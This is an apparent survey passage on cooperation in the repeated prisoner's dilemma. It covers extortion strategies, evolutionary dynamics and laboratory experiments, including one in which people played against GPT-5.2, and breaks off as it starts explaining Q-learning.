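A strategy can be exploitable and still do well if nobody in its environment exploits it. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit programs to a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament. Tit-for-tat had the highest average score, although it did not beat any single opponent. Hilbe and colleagues note that tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won if anyone had entered it. But an opponent that defects every other round never triggers retaliation, and averages 4 points per round while tit-for-two-tats averages 1.5. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*,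 Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found that none did well in every kind of tournament.

### Extortion

An exploiter doesn't have to defect all the time. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), the computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson presented a family of strategies that make full cooperation the co-player's best reply while the exploiter keeps most of the gains. Press and Dyson called them zero-determinant strategies because the proof sets the determinant of a certain matrix to zero.

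One of their examples guarantees that the extortioner's payoff above the mutual-defection level of 1 is exactly three times the co-player's. It remembers only the last round and cooperates with these probabilities:

| Last round (extortioner's move first) | C, C | C, D | D, C | D, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of cooperating next | 11/13 | 1/2 | 7/26 | 0 |
| Probability of switching moves | 4/26 | 13/26 | 7/26 | 0 |
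| Extortioner's surplus minus 3 × co-player's surplus | −4 | −13 | +7 | 0 |

A player's surplus here is its payoff minus 1. After mutual cooperation, for instance, both players have a surplus of 2, and 2 − 3 × 2 = −4.

The last two rows explain why the strategy works. They contain the same numbers, apart from the minus signs and the division by 26. Over a long game, the extortioner switches from cooperation to defection as often as it switches back, give or take one. So, on average, 4 times the number of C, C rounds plus 13 times the number of C, D rounds must equal 7 times the number of D, C rounds. Adding up the bottom-row entries for every round therefore gives zero, which means the extortioner's total surplus is three times the co-player's. This holds for any co-player, including one that remembers every earlier round.

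A co-player that always defects soon reduces both players' payoffs to 1 per round. If the co-player always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the rest, so the extortioner averages 3.73 per round and the co-player 1.91. That is the most the co-player can get against the extortioner, but it is well below the 3 it would get if both players always cooperated.

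A co-player that adjusts its behaviour only to raise its own payoff will keep moving towards full cooperation, because each step increases its score. Each point it gains gives the extortioner three points. Press and Dyson simulated this with a harsher extortioner that took five times the co-player's surplus. In all ten runs, the co-player made small changes that raised its own score and ended up at the extortioner's preferred outcome, with 3.94 for the extortioner and 1.59 for itself. They had no proof that this always happens, but they found no exceptions in a much larger number of runs.

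A co-player that recognises what is going on has another option. It can refuse to cooperate, giving up 0.91 a round to cost the extortioner 2.73, and hope for better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept the offer or leave both with nothing. Refusing makes sense only if the extortioner might respond. If the extortioner has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", in their phrase, the co-player just loses money. An agent that learns only from its own payoffs never gets as far as this decision. (Simulated agents that learn by reward can also extort one another.)

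Extortion has limits. As an extortioner's share grows, its co-player's best payoff falls towards 1, the payoff for mutual defection, and the reason to cooperate disappears. If mutual defection paid more than 2.5, a co-player that had always defected would lose by taking its first small steps towards cooperation, so gradual learning might never start. Two extortioners that meet earn only 1 each, because neither cooperates after mutual defection.

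### Partners and rivals

Hilbe and colleagues sort many of these strategies into two classes.

A **partner** strategy earns R a round against a copy of itself, and no opponent can earn more than R against it. An opponent earns R only if the partner does too. Partners are never the first to defect.

A **rival** strategy earns at least as much as its opponent, whatever the opponent does. When another round is not certain, a rival can never be the first to cooperate. Always Defect and the extortion strategies are rivals.

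Grim trigger and tit-for-tat are partners when δ is above their thresholds, and generous tit-for-tat is a partner if its forgiveness stays below the limit. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, win-stay lose-shift is not a partner at any δ, because a constant defector gets at least 3 against it, while win-stay lose-shift gets much less. Always Cooperate is neither a partner nor a rival.

An opponent cannot profit by exploiting a partner, but a spiteful or stubborn opponent can still hurt it. Generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/4 averages 0.75 against Always Defect, which averages 2. The defector could have earned 3 by cooperating, so defecting lowers both players' payoffs. A rival never earns less than its opponent, but two rivals earn only 1 each, while two partners earn 3 each.

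*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) identifies the partners among strategies that react to the co-player's last n moves. These partners can sustain cooperation even against an opponent that remembers more. A longer memory can also make a strategy both a partner and a rival. CAPRI, described in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, looks at the last three rounds and is both when players do not discount the future.

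Hilbe and colleagues found that, in simulated populations, partners did best when cooperation was very profitable, populations were large and errors were rare. Rivals did best in small populations and short games. In a population of two, a strategy spreads by earning more than the one other player, so lowering that player's payoff is as useful as raising its own. In a large population, hurting one co-player barely changes how a strategy compares with everyone else.

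This is also why extortion rarely lasts in large populations. Once extortioners are common, they mostly meet each other and earn little. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) shows that selection replaces them with generous strategies, which accept less than their opponents when cooperation fails. Extortioners can still help cooperation get started. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) points out that in a population of defectors, extortioners always defect and earn as much as the others, so they can spread by chance. More cooperative strategies can then replace them.

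### How cooperation erodes when nobody defects

Chance can also undermine cooperation. Unconditional cooperators can spread by random drift in a population of tit-for-tat players who make no mistakes, and once there are enough of them, defectors can invade. The number needed depends on δ.

Suppose a defector enters a population in which a share *a* of the players cooperate unconditionally and the rest play tit-for-tat. In a long game, the defector averages 5 against an unconditional cooperator and 1 against a tit-for-tat player, so its overall average is 1 + 4*a*. This exceeds the residents' average of 3 when *a* is above 1/2. If δ is 0.8, the first round counts for more, and the threshold falls to 0.375. Defectors spread only if *a* is above the threshold. Until a defector arrives, everyone cooperates in every round, so the players' behaviour doesn't show whether the population is vulnerable.

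Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that every strategy without randomness is open to this kind of drift, because another strategy can behave the same way except in situations that never come up when the two meet.

García and van Veelen (2016) proved in *In and out of equilibrium I* that if δ is high enough, every equilibrium has some newcomer that is harmless by itself but can let another strategy invade. They call this an indirect invasion. Indirect invasions can also move a population from defection to cooperation. Suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies its opponent's last move, behaves just like Always Defect among defectors, so it can drift into the population. Once it has, a strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies can invade, because its early cooperation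 leads suspicious tit-for-tat to cooperate.

To see how often this happens, they simulated populations whose strategies could become arbitrarily complicated through mutation. The populations alternated between cooperation and defection. With more than 500 players, indirect invasions caused over 80% of the moves away from an equilibrium, and with 1,000 players they caused up to 100%. In a later paper, *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), García and van Veelen argue that cleverer strategies would not stop the cycles, because the proof covers every deterministic strategy. They think the way new strategies arise has more influence on how much of the time a population cooperates.

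### Why forgiving strategies can still be robust

The argument about drift depends on strategies earning equal payoffs, and mistakes can break those ties. If every player occasionally makes mistakes, every situation eventually comes up, and a strategy that handles some of them badly will earn less. Boyd himself showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable, provided it is the best response to itself after every possible history.

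Mistakes can keep unconditional cooperators out of a population of win-stay lose-shift players. If a win-stay lose-shift player accidentally defects against an unconditional cooperator, it gets 5, a good payoff, so it keeps defecting until another accident. The unconditional cooperator gets 0 in each of those rounds, so it no longer earns as much as the win-stay lose-shift players and cannot spread by drift.

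Many strategies pass Boyd's test, including uncooperative ones. Dal Bó and Pujals (2020), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, use a stricter test, which a strategy passes if it can repel every invasion up to some fixed size, no matter which finite set of strategies takes part, when players are very patient and mistakes are very rare. Always Defect fails this test. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and no mistakes, it resists grim trigger only while grim trigger's share of the population is below (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1). This threshold, which is the belief threshold p* from the last section applied to a population, is 14% at δ = 0.8 but only 0.5% at δ = 0.99.

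Grim trigger fails for a similar reason, as does any strategy that can reach a point after which it defects forever. A mutant could play like grim trigger but offer to cooperate again after an accident, which Dal Bó and Pujals call a "secret handshake". The offer loses the mutant a little in one round against an ordinary grim-trigger player, but two mutants cooperate for the rest of the game, while two grim-trigger players would be earning 1 each. Even if accidents are rare, the payoffs after them decide which strategy spreads, because the two strategies earn the same the rest of the time. If players are patient, even a very small group of mutants can spread.

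Strategies that punish and then forgive can pass. Dal Bó and Pujals prove this for a class that includes win-stay lose-shift and trigger strategies that return to cooperation after a fixed number of rounds. The punishment must still last long enough for the payoffs. When g is 1, this rules out win-stay lose-shift, because it punishes for a single round.

This result is compatible with García and van Veelen's. Their players make no mistakes, so harmless mutants can accumulate without limit. Dal Bó and Pujals assume a small rate of mistakes and consider invasions below a certain size. Whether cooperation lasts in practice may therefore depend on how often players make mistakes. Regular small mistakes reveal which players retaliate, and they give conditional cooperators an advantage that they lack when no one makes mistakes.

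### When the payoffs evolve too

All these models keep the payoffs fixed while strategies change. *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2014) lets both change together. Its players play a donation game, in which a player who cooperates loses C and the co-player gains B. The population has 100 players, and the payoffs start at B = 3 and C = 1. Strategies depend only on the outcome of the last round. Players copy those who earn more, and occasional mutations introduce new strategies.

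At first only strategies could mutate, and cooperation became common. Stewart and Plotkin then let the benefit B and the cost C mutate too, linked by B = 1.25C + 1.75, so larger benefits came with larger costs. Two cooperators earn B − C each, which increases with C, so selection in a cooperative population favoured players with higher B and C. But as C rose, B/C fell, which made defection relatively more tempting, and defectors eventually took over.

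The table below applies their formulas to three points along this path. The last column is the highest safe rate of forgiveness for generous tit-for-tat, which is 1 − C/B in this game.

| Cost C | Benefit B | Reward for mutual cooperation, B − C | Temptation gain g | Limit on forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 1.67 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 13 | 4 | 2.25 | 0.31 |

The payoff from mutual cooperation is twice as high at the end of this path as at the beginning, yet the population's average payoff often fell because hardly anyone was cooperating. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger remained safe throughout, since the game has no last round and no discounting, which lets them deter defection at any B above C. Win-stay lose-shift stops being robust once B/C falls below 2, which happens when C reaches about 2.3, and forgiving strategies stop being robust one after another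 as B/C falls. Random mutation then produces robust cooperative strategies less often and robust defecting ones more often, so cooperation collapsed even though it was still an equilibrium.

The result depends on the trade-off between benefit and cost. Cooperation remained stable when mutations raised the benefit without changing the cost, and cooperative strategies became more common when costs rose faster than benefits. In another version, players could also evolve to recover part of what they lost to defectors. The population first collapsed into defection and then settled into taking turns, by which time the game was no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

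Stewart and Plotkin had biology in mind, with examples such as marine bacteria that share iron-collecting molecules. The mechanism could also apply to trading partners. Two companies that have dealt honestly for years have good reason to place larger orders, which may raise the profit from cheating faster than the profit from honest trade. An agent whose habits suited small orders might then be too forgiving for large ones.

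### When a habit of compliance is exploitable

A co-player can profit from an agent's cooperative habit only if it can predict the agent's response well enough. Random forgiveness is therefore safer than scheduled forgiveness. An agent that let every bad crate pass in the last week of the month would forgive less than a quarter of the time, which is within the limit of 1/3. But a co-player that noticed the pattern could ship rejects only in those weeks, make an extra $2,000 each time and never face retaliation.

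A co-player can also test how an agent responds to defection. Suppose δ is 0.8 and the co-player doesn't know whether the agent always cooperates or plays tit-for-tat. It can defect once to find out. If the agent retaliates, the co-player accepts one round of punishment and cooperates from then on, for a total of 14.6 points instead of 15. If the agent doesn't retaliate, the co-player keeps defecting and expects 25. The test is worthwhile if the chance that the agent always cooperates is above about 4%. If the alternative were grim trigger instead of tit-for-tat, one defection would reduce the co-player's total to 9, and the chance would have to be above 37.5%. Tit-for-tat resumes cooperating once the co-player does, which protects it from long feuds but also lets co-players search for agents that always cooperate while losing little when they meet tit-for-tat instead.

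The agent's response must also lower the co-player's payoff by more than the co-player gained by defecting. Always Cooperate doesn't respond at all, and tit-for-two-tats and overgenerous tit-for-tat respond too weakly. How strong the response must be depends on g and δ.

Even a strong response to defection has no effect on a defector that has already left. Every strategy in the first table except Always Defect cooperates in the first round, so an exploiter that could find a new partner using one of these cooperative strategies every round would earn 5 each time. Delays make this less attractive. If the exploiter had to spend one round earning 1 before each new partnership, it would average 3, the same as an honest player. Records of past conduct, such as the seller ratings that Wolitzky discusses, discourage exploitation by making new partners harder to find.

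Having the power to end a relationship can also help a player exploit a partner without leaving. Hilbe and colleagues describe an experiment in which one randomly chosen participant could replace a co-player every ten rounds, and the replaced player then couldn't earn anything for a while. Participants with this power learned to keep their co-players cooperating while cooperating much less themselves.

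A last round that only the exploiter knows about also removes the threat of retaliation. In the crate example, a conditional cooperator at the closing company loses $3,000 in the final week. If the agent there ships good parts whatever happens, the other agent could have taken $3,000 from it every week since learning that it does so.

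## Laboratory experiments with people

In a laboratory, researchers can choose g, ℓ and δ and check whether people's choices follow the theoretical thresholds. Participants usually sit at separate computers and play a supergame for money with someone they can't identify. When the supergame ends, everyone gets a new co-player and starts again, sometimes dozens of times in a session.

### How experience changes cooperation

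In the first of these experiments, repetition made little difference. Roth and Murnighan had each person play one supergame per treatment against a programmed opponent. When they raised δ from 0.105 to 0.895, first-round cooperation rose only from 19% to 36%.

Dal Bó and Fréchette found that δ matters much more once people have some practice. Their pooled data come from 15 papers and cover 32 combinations of δ, g and ℓ, with 157,170 choices by 2,415 people. They estimate that, with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs, the same increase in δ would add about 13 percentage points to first-round cooperation in a person's first supergame, 39 points in the seventh and 61 points in the fifteenth.

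The table below shows how often people cooperated in the first round of a supergame. It divides the treatments by whether mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium and by whether it is risk dominant.

| Treatments | Supergame 1 | Supergame 7 | Supergame 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation can be an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation is not risk dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
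| Cooperation is risk dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

When cooperation could not be an equilibrium, about a third of people cooperated at first, and most of them soon stopped. The cooperation rate hardly changed when it could be an equilibrium, so the gap between the two cases widened mainly because people learned to defect in the first case. Some of the change between the seventh and fifteenth supergames may come from a change in the sample, since only 1,030 people played fifteen.

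People seem to learn mostly from the co-players they happen to meet. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that a person whose last co-player opened with cooperation is 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation against the next one, who is almost always someone else. If the previous supergame happened to last 15 rounds instead of 5, that adds another 6 points. Misunderstanding δ does not explain this. When Dal Bó asked participants how many rounds to expect, 71% gave the exact answer for δ = 1/2 and 56% for δ = 3/4, and the average guesses were close to correct.

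This kind of learning can push similar groups of people in opposite directions. In the first supergame, between a third and a half of people cooperate, almost regardless of the payoffs. If the belief threshold is 0.1, that is far more than enough cooperators to make cooperation worthwhile, so people who try it do well and their co-players become more optimistic. If the threshold is 0.8, people who cooperate lose money on average and give up, which makes everyone else more pessimistic. This may be why risk dominance, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, is a useful dividing line. When the threshold is close to the share of people who cooperate at first, a few chance encounters could decide where a group ends up.

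Experience doesn't make everyone behave alike. People who cooperated in the first round of their first supergame were 29 percentage points more likely to cooperate later, even after Dal Bó and Fréchette accounted for the payoffs, δ and recent co-players.

### Why the belief threshold predicts cooperation

The critical continuation probability depends only on g, but people also respond to ℓ. Five treatments from the pooled data show how much ignoring ℓ can mislead. The fourth column shows how far δ is above its critical value, the fifth shows the belief threshold p*, and the last shows first-round cooperation in the seventh supergame.

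| δ | g | ℓ | Margin above critical δ | Belief threshold p* | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.875 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 86% |
| 0.95 | 2.57 | 1.86 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 1.17 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 44% |
| 0.875 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.54 | 0.35 | about a third |
| 0.75 | 1 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.80 | almost none |

In the fourth treatment, cooperation was risk dominant and δ was far above its critical value, yet only about a third of people cooperated. Risk dominance therefore does not guarantee that most people will cooperate. A cooperator who met a defector lost 3.5 times what mutual cooperation adds in a round, so caution made sense. Where cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk dominant, people cooperate about as rarely as they do in one-shot games.

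If cooperation is risk dominant, then by the fifteenth supergame, raising p* by 0.1 lowers first-round cooperation by about 11 percentage points. If it is not, p* has no clear effect, presumably because few people are still trying to cooperate.

The distance between δ and the value at which cooperation becomes risk dominant also depends on ℓ, and it predicts cooperation about as well as the belief threshold does. In the pooled data the two measures are so closely correlated (−0.92) that Dal Bó and Fréchette could not tell which is better. They prefer the belief threshold on theoretical grounds.

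### The strategies people use

Few people use strategies that a co-player could easily exploit. Dal Bó and Fréchette collected estimates of the strategies people used in 17 treatments. Some estimates came from fitting strategies to people's moves, and others from asking people to specify a complete plan. Always Cooperate accounted for 8% or less in every treatment but one, where it reached 24%. That treatment had the conditions most favourable to cooperation, with δ at 7/8 and g and ℓ at 1/3. Always Defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together made up most of the strategies in 15 of the 17 treatments. Win-stay lose-shift was never common.

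People choose different strategies when the incentives change. Dal Bó and Fréchette asked people for their plans in an experiment that included two treatments with δ = 3/4. When g was 0.09, 12% of people chose Always Defect, 35% chose grim trigger and 30% chose tit-for-tat. When g was 2.57 and ℓ was also higher, 47% chose Always Defect, 10% chose grim trigger and 10% chose tit-for-tat. Most people who cooperate therefore do so conditionally, and fewer people try to cooperate when the temptation to defect is large.

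Generosity plays a smaller role in cooperation than one might expect. Dreber and colleagues (2014) compared how much people gave away in a dictator game with how often they cooperated in repeated games. The two were unrelated when cooperation could be an equilibrium, but generous people cooperated more when it could not. Most participants said they had cooperated mainly to earn the most points in the long run.

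### When the incentives change

Most of these experiments compare different people playing under different incentives. To find out whether cooperation survives a change, researchers have to change the incentives for people who are already cooperating.

Fréchette and Yuksel (2014) changed the payoffs partway through a session. At first, δ was 0.75 and g and ℓ were both 0.4. Cooperating was then worthwhile for anyone who believed that at least 14% of co-players were conditional cooperators, and most people used grim trigger or tit-for-tat. The new payoffs made mutual cooperation impossible to sustain, which at this δ means that g was above 3. Players could still have gained by taking turns exploiting each other. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette, cooperation fell quickly and substantially. There were some signs of turn-taking, but people cooperated so rarely that it was hard to tell whether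 they were taking turns.

In a 2016 experiment with 168 people, the payoffs stayed the same and δ changed. Half the groups played 25 rounds with δ at 7/8 and then 25 with δ at 1/8, where cooperation can't be an equilibrium. The other groups played in the opposite order. After the switch to short games, people kept cooperating fairly often at first, but only for a few games. People who started with the short games behaved in much the same way, so if the early cooperation was a habit wearing off, it didn't have to come from the long games. Those people may have brought the habit from everyday life, or they may have needed a few games to work out what to do. The people who had played long games first ended up cooperating even less in the short games than the others did. When δ rose instead, people immediately started cooperating at a high rate.

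In that experiment, people received new instructions and new co-players when δ changed, and everyone knew about the change. A crate agent that learns of the other company's closure, by contrast, still has its old partner, which doesn't know that this week is the last.

Reuben and Suetens (2012) came closer to this situation. They let players submit two choices for a round, one to use if the round was the last and one to use if it wasn't. Players cooperated less in the choice for a last round. One player in each pair could also make their choice depend on the other's, and few of these players cooperated in a last round even when the other player did. Most of the cooperation in this experiment therefore depended on there being more rounds to come. Cooperation was not an equilibrium in this game, but Cabral and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern in a different game where it was.

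### A known last round

When people know which round is the last, they cooperate for most of the game and defect near the end, although standard theory predicts defection from the start. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018) combined earlier experiments with a new one and found that last-round cooperation always fell close to zero. As people gained experience, they increasingly used threshold strategies, in which a player cooperates conditionally up to a planned round and defects from then on. The planned round slowly moved earlier.

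Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, studied why it moves so slowly by asking people what they expected. Some of their 302 participants played games of exactly eight rounds, and the rest played games with δ = 7/8, which also last eight rounds on average. The payoffs were 63, 51, 39 and 22 points, so g = 1 and ℓ ≈ 1.4. After four supergames, the experimenters began asking participants in every round how likely it was that the co-player had just cooperated, and paid them for accuracy.

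By the end of the experiment, slightly more than 80% of people cooperated in the first round of both games. In the eighth round, fewer than 20% cooperated in the fixed-length game, while cooperation stayed high in the game that might continue. People expected this difference. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, they put the chance that their co-player would cooperate again at less than 60% if the eighth round was the last, and at more than 95% if it might not be. The first seven rounds were identical in both cases, so people were not simply assuming that past behavior would continue.

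However, people didn't expect cooperation to collapse as early as it did. Among pairs who had cooperated for six rounds of the fixed-length game, they overestimated cooperation in round seven by 13 percentage points.

A mistake of this size can be enough to keep someone cooperating. Suppose two players have cooperated for six of the eight rounds. One of them is deciding whether to defect now or wait until the last round, and the other player is one of the three types below.

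| Co-player's plan | Points from defecting now | Points from waiting until round eight | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate to the end unless cheated | 63 + 39 = 102 | 51 + 63 = 114 | +12 |
| Defect in round eight | 63 + 39 = 102 | 51 + 39 = 90 | −12 |
| Defect from round seven | 39 + 39 = 78 | 22 + 39 = 61 | −17 |

Waiting to defect is worthwhile only if a player thinks the co-player is more likely than not to cooperate to the end. People's reported beliefs were close to that threshold, so slight overoptimism could delay defection by a round.

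In the later supergames, about 30% of people planned to start defecting in round seven and 22% in round eight. Those who planned to wait until round eight apparently ignored the possibility that others would start in round seven. Aoyagi and colleagues estimate that about 80% of people cooperated more than they should have, given how others actually played, although their plans were mostly reasonable given what they believed.

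More practice might eventually correct these beliefs and eliminate cooperation. Suri's *Does cooperation in the prisoner’s dilemma unravel after ridiculously many repeated plays?* describes an experiment in which Mao, Dworkin, Suri and Watts tested this by having 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. The first defection came earlier and earlier for about a week, and then its timing stabilized. Around 40% of the players kept refusing to defect first, even though this cost them money. Their cooperation made it worthwhile for others to delay defecting.

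### Beliefs and best replies

In the game with an uncertain end, people underestimated first-round cooperation by 11 percentage points, even after many supergames. With these payoffs, the belief threshold is only about 0.19, so someone who thinks a co-player has a 30% chance of being a conditional cooperator should cooperate. Yet only 39% of people who put the chance of cooperation below 50% cooperated, compared with 94% of those who put it above 50%.

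Some people hardly changed their expectations with experience. In 58% of cases, first-round beliefs were more than 20 percentage points away from the cooperation rate the person had experienced. About 10% of people in this game played like unconditional defectors. Their reported beliefs best fit an expectation that everybody else would defect too, although more than 80% of people were opening with cooperation. People generally overestimated how similar others were to themselves. Aoyagi and colleagues point out that such beliefs are hard to correct because the situations that would distinguish the common strategies rarely come up.

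People can choose badly even when they know exactly what the co-player will do, so wrong beliefs are not the only problem. In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021), people played against robots and were told that the robots used grim trigger, so they only had to judge whether δ was high enough to justify cooperating. Many still failed to choose the best reply, and some kept a bias towards cooperation.

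Aoyagi and colleagues, by contrast, observed mostly reasonable choices, possibly because their game was easy to play well. Its threshold was so low that cooperation was the best choice for almost anyone who wasn't very pessimistic. Finding the exact point at which defection starts to pay is harder. The thresholds therefore predict how cooperation varies across games better than they predict what a particular person will do close to a threshold.

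### Habits that carry over to new games

Peysakhovich and Rand found that the carry-over extended beyond giving money to passive strangers. In a trust game, one player can send money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the recipient decides how much to return. People from the cooperative environment returned 34% of the tripled money, compared with 22% for people from the uncooperative environment. In a second experiment, bystanders could pay to reduce the earnings of someone who had acted selfishly, and those from the cooperative environment were more willing to do so.

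Differences in mood or money seem unlikely to explain why the cooperative group was more generous. The two groups reported similar moods, and the experimenters had given the uncooperative group more money at the start. But the experimenters assigned environments to whole sessions rather than to individuals, and the first experiment had only six sessions. One unusual session could therefore have had a large influence on the results, although the online repeat makes this less of a worry.

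*From good institutions to good norms* describes a group game in which a central authority punished people who contributed too little. People who had played under this authority gave more in a later dictator game than people who had played without it, but the authority had no significant direct effect on their willingness to punish others. Chang had people play two repeated prisoner's dilemmas in a row and found that the first influenced how much they cooperated in the second.

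The 2016 experiment in which δ changed halfway gives less support to the idea that recent experience of cooperation makes people generous. Participants played a dictator game before and after the repeated games, and they gave less the second time whether they had just finished the long games or the short ones. If the idea were right, those who finished with the long games should have given more. This was not an exact replication, because everyone had experienced both environments. People also cooperated only about 55% of the time in the long games, which may be too little to form a habit. But cooperation was only 58% in the cooperative environment of Peysakhovich and Rand's second experiment, and people there were still more willing to punish selfishness.

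The psychological explanation is less certain. Peysakhovich and Rand argue that people come to do intuitively what usually benefits them, and that they can override this intuition by stopping to think. In an earlier experiment that supported this idea, Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) found that people cooperate more when they have to decide quickly. Bouwmeester and colleagues repeated that experiment in many laboratories and found no causal effect of time pressure. Their result weakens the case that intuition is responsible for the carry-over, but does not contradict the carry-over itself.

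### People and machines

People may treat a machine differently from a person, even if both play the same way. Karpus and colleagues (2021) studied one-shot games in which people played with either a human or an AI. According to *Playing Against the Machine*, they found that people expected the AI to be as cooperative as a human, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Fear of being cheated can't explain the lower cooperation, because people expected the same treatment from both. People may therefore defect against an AI agent that habitually cooperates, even if they would have treated a human better.

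In a one-shot game, however, the AI can't retaliate. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) studied repeated games, in which it can. Anwar and Georgalos recruited 234 participants at two British universities between March and June 2026. Each person played seven supergames with δ at 0.8 and payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0 points, so g was about 0.5, ℓ was 1.3 and the belief threshold was 0.27. Most participants played against GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, and knew that they were playing against an AI. The model started each supergame with no memory of earlier ones.

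The participants were in four groups, which differed in who the co-player was and when the two could exchange written messages.

| Co-player and chat | People | Participants' cooperation | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 54 | 49% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, one chat before each supergame | 72 | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 54 | 85% | 83% |
| Another participant, chat before every round | 54 | 76% | 69% |

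**Without chat**, GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least 98% of supergames, while participants did so in 50–65%. The model's later moves mostly fit tit-for-tat. Against tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns an expected 150 points per supergame and always defecting earns 105, yet the moves of about 40% of participants best fit Always Defect. Cooperation broke down in 64% of supergames, and the human defected first in 99.6% of those breakdowns. Participants opened with defection in about 42% of all supergames, so most of the breakdowns probably happened in the first round, and the rest came after both players had cooperated.

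These people gained 7 points in the round when they first defected against the AI, but they usually lost more than that afterwards, because the model retaliated for 2.4 rounds on average and often until the end of the supergame. Some of them seem to have learned this. The share of rounds in which both players cooperated rose from 34% in the first three supergames to 52% in the last three.

A single conversation before the first round raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added less than one point. Conversation before play has had similar effects between humans. Andres found increases of 48 and 57 percentage points, and Boczoń and colleagues found that it raised initial cooperation in groups of four from almost no one to nearly everyone.

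Humans who play each other also benefit from further chat later in the game. In an experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) with the same basic payoffs, chatting before every round raised cooperation by 11 points more than a single chat at the start. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people use these later conversations to repair broken agreements. GPT-5.2 rarely broke an agreement, so there was less to repair. When cooperation with GPT-5.2 broke down, the human had defected first in 82% of cases with one chat and 95% with repeated chat.

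Participants cooperated with GPT-5.2 slightly more than with another person when they could chat before every round. The difference of 8 percentage points was borderline statistically significant and shrank to 3 points in the last three supergames. Their strategies seemed to differ too. Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy against humans, at 40%, but was absent against the AI. Always Cooperate was the most common strategy against the AI, also at 40%. However, these strategies differ only after a defection, and only 16% of rounds followed one in the group that chatted with the AI every round.

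Anwar and Georgalos also report that participants kept at least 94% of their promises to cooperate if the other player did, but carried out only half of their threats to punish. These figures combine humans and GPT-5.2, and the model wrote nearly all of these promises and threats. In the group with repeated chat, humans wrote only about 14 of roughly 560 threats. The finding is therefore mostly about GPT-5.2, which often threatened to punish defection and then didn't. A co-player who noticed this could exploit it.

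The experiment has other weaknesses. The two groups that chatted with the AI were in Lancaster, and the other two were in Birmingham, so differences between the student populations could account for part of the effect of chat. Such differences could explain a gap of 8 points, but probably not one of 35. The experiment also lacked a group of humans who played each other without chat. Dvorak and Fehrler had such a group, and it cooperated only 26% of the time, compared with 49% for the people who played GPT-5.2 without chat. However, their game randomly changed one move in ten, which raised the belief threshold to 0.40, so people had more reason to defect.

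### Small stakes and student samples

The temptations to defect in these experiments are tiny. In Peysakhovich and Rand's cooperative environment, defecting on a cooperator gained a player about 3 cents. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, it gained 56 pence only if the experimenters drew that supergame for payment, or 8 pence on average. Participants in Aoyagi and colleagues' experiment earned an average of $35 for the whole session.

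Dal Bó and Fréchette found no effect of the scale of payoffs, but all of their data come from laboratory games, so this is weak evidence about a manager who could make $47,000 by cheating once. A person may not bother to betray someone for 3 cents, or even to work out whether to do so. On the other hand, a real business partner knows who cheated and can tell others, unlike laboratory players, who are anonymous and interact only briefly.

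Most participants are university students, though Peysakhovich and Rand's online sample suggests that the carry-over to giving is not limited to them. Within the student samples, risk aversion, gender, patience and economics training have no consistent effect on cooperation when it can be an equilibrium, but intelligence may matter. Proto and colleagues (2014) grouped people by IQ score before they played. With a high δ, the higher- and lower-scoring groups started out alike, but the higher-scoring group learned to cooperate more. If this holds generally, experiments with students at selective universities could overstate how much other people would learn to cooperate.

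## Simulations of agents that learn by reward

Unlike people in laboratory experiments, simulated learners usually start with no experience of dealing with others, so any cooperation they show must come from the rewards in the game. Researchers can also read a simple learner's strategy from its memory instead of inferring it from its moves.

### How Q-learning works

Most of these simulations use Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The agent keeps a table of estimates, one for each action in each state. If it remembers only the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, there are four states and two actions, so the table has eight entries. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted payoff from taking action a in state s and choosing the best-looking action from then on. After each round, the agent updates one entry:

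new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (payoff + δ × highest Q in the next state).

The learning rate α sets how much weight the agent gives its latest experience. The agent usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but with probability ε it explores by choosing an action at random.

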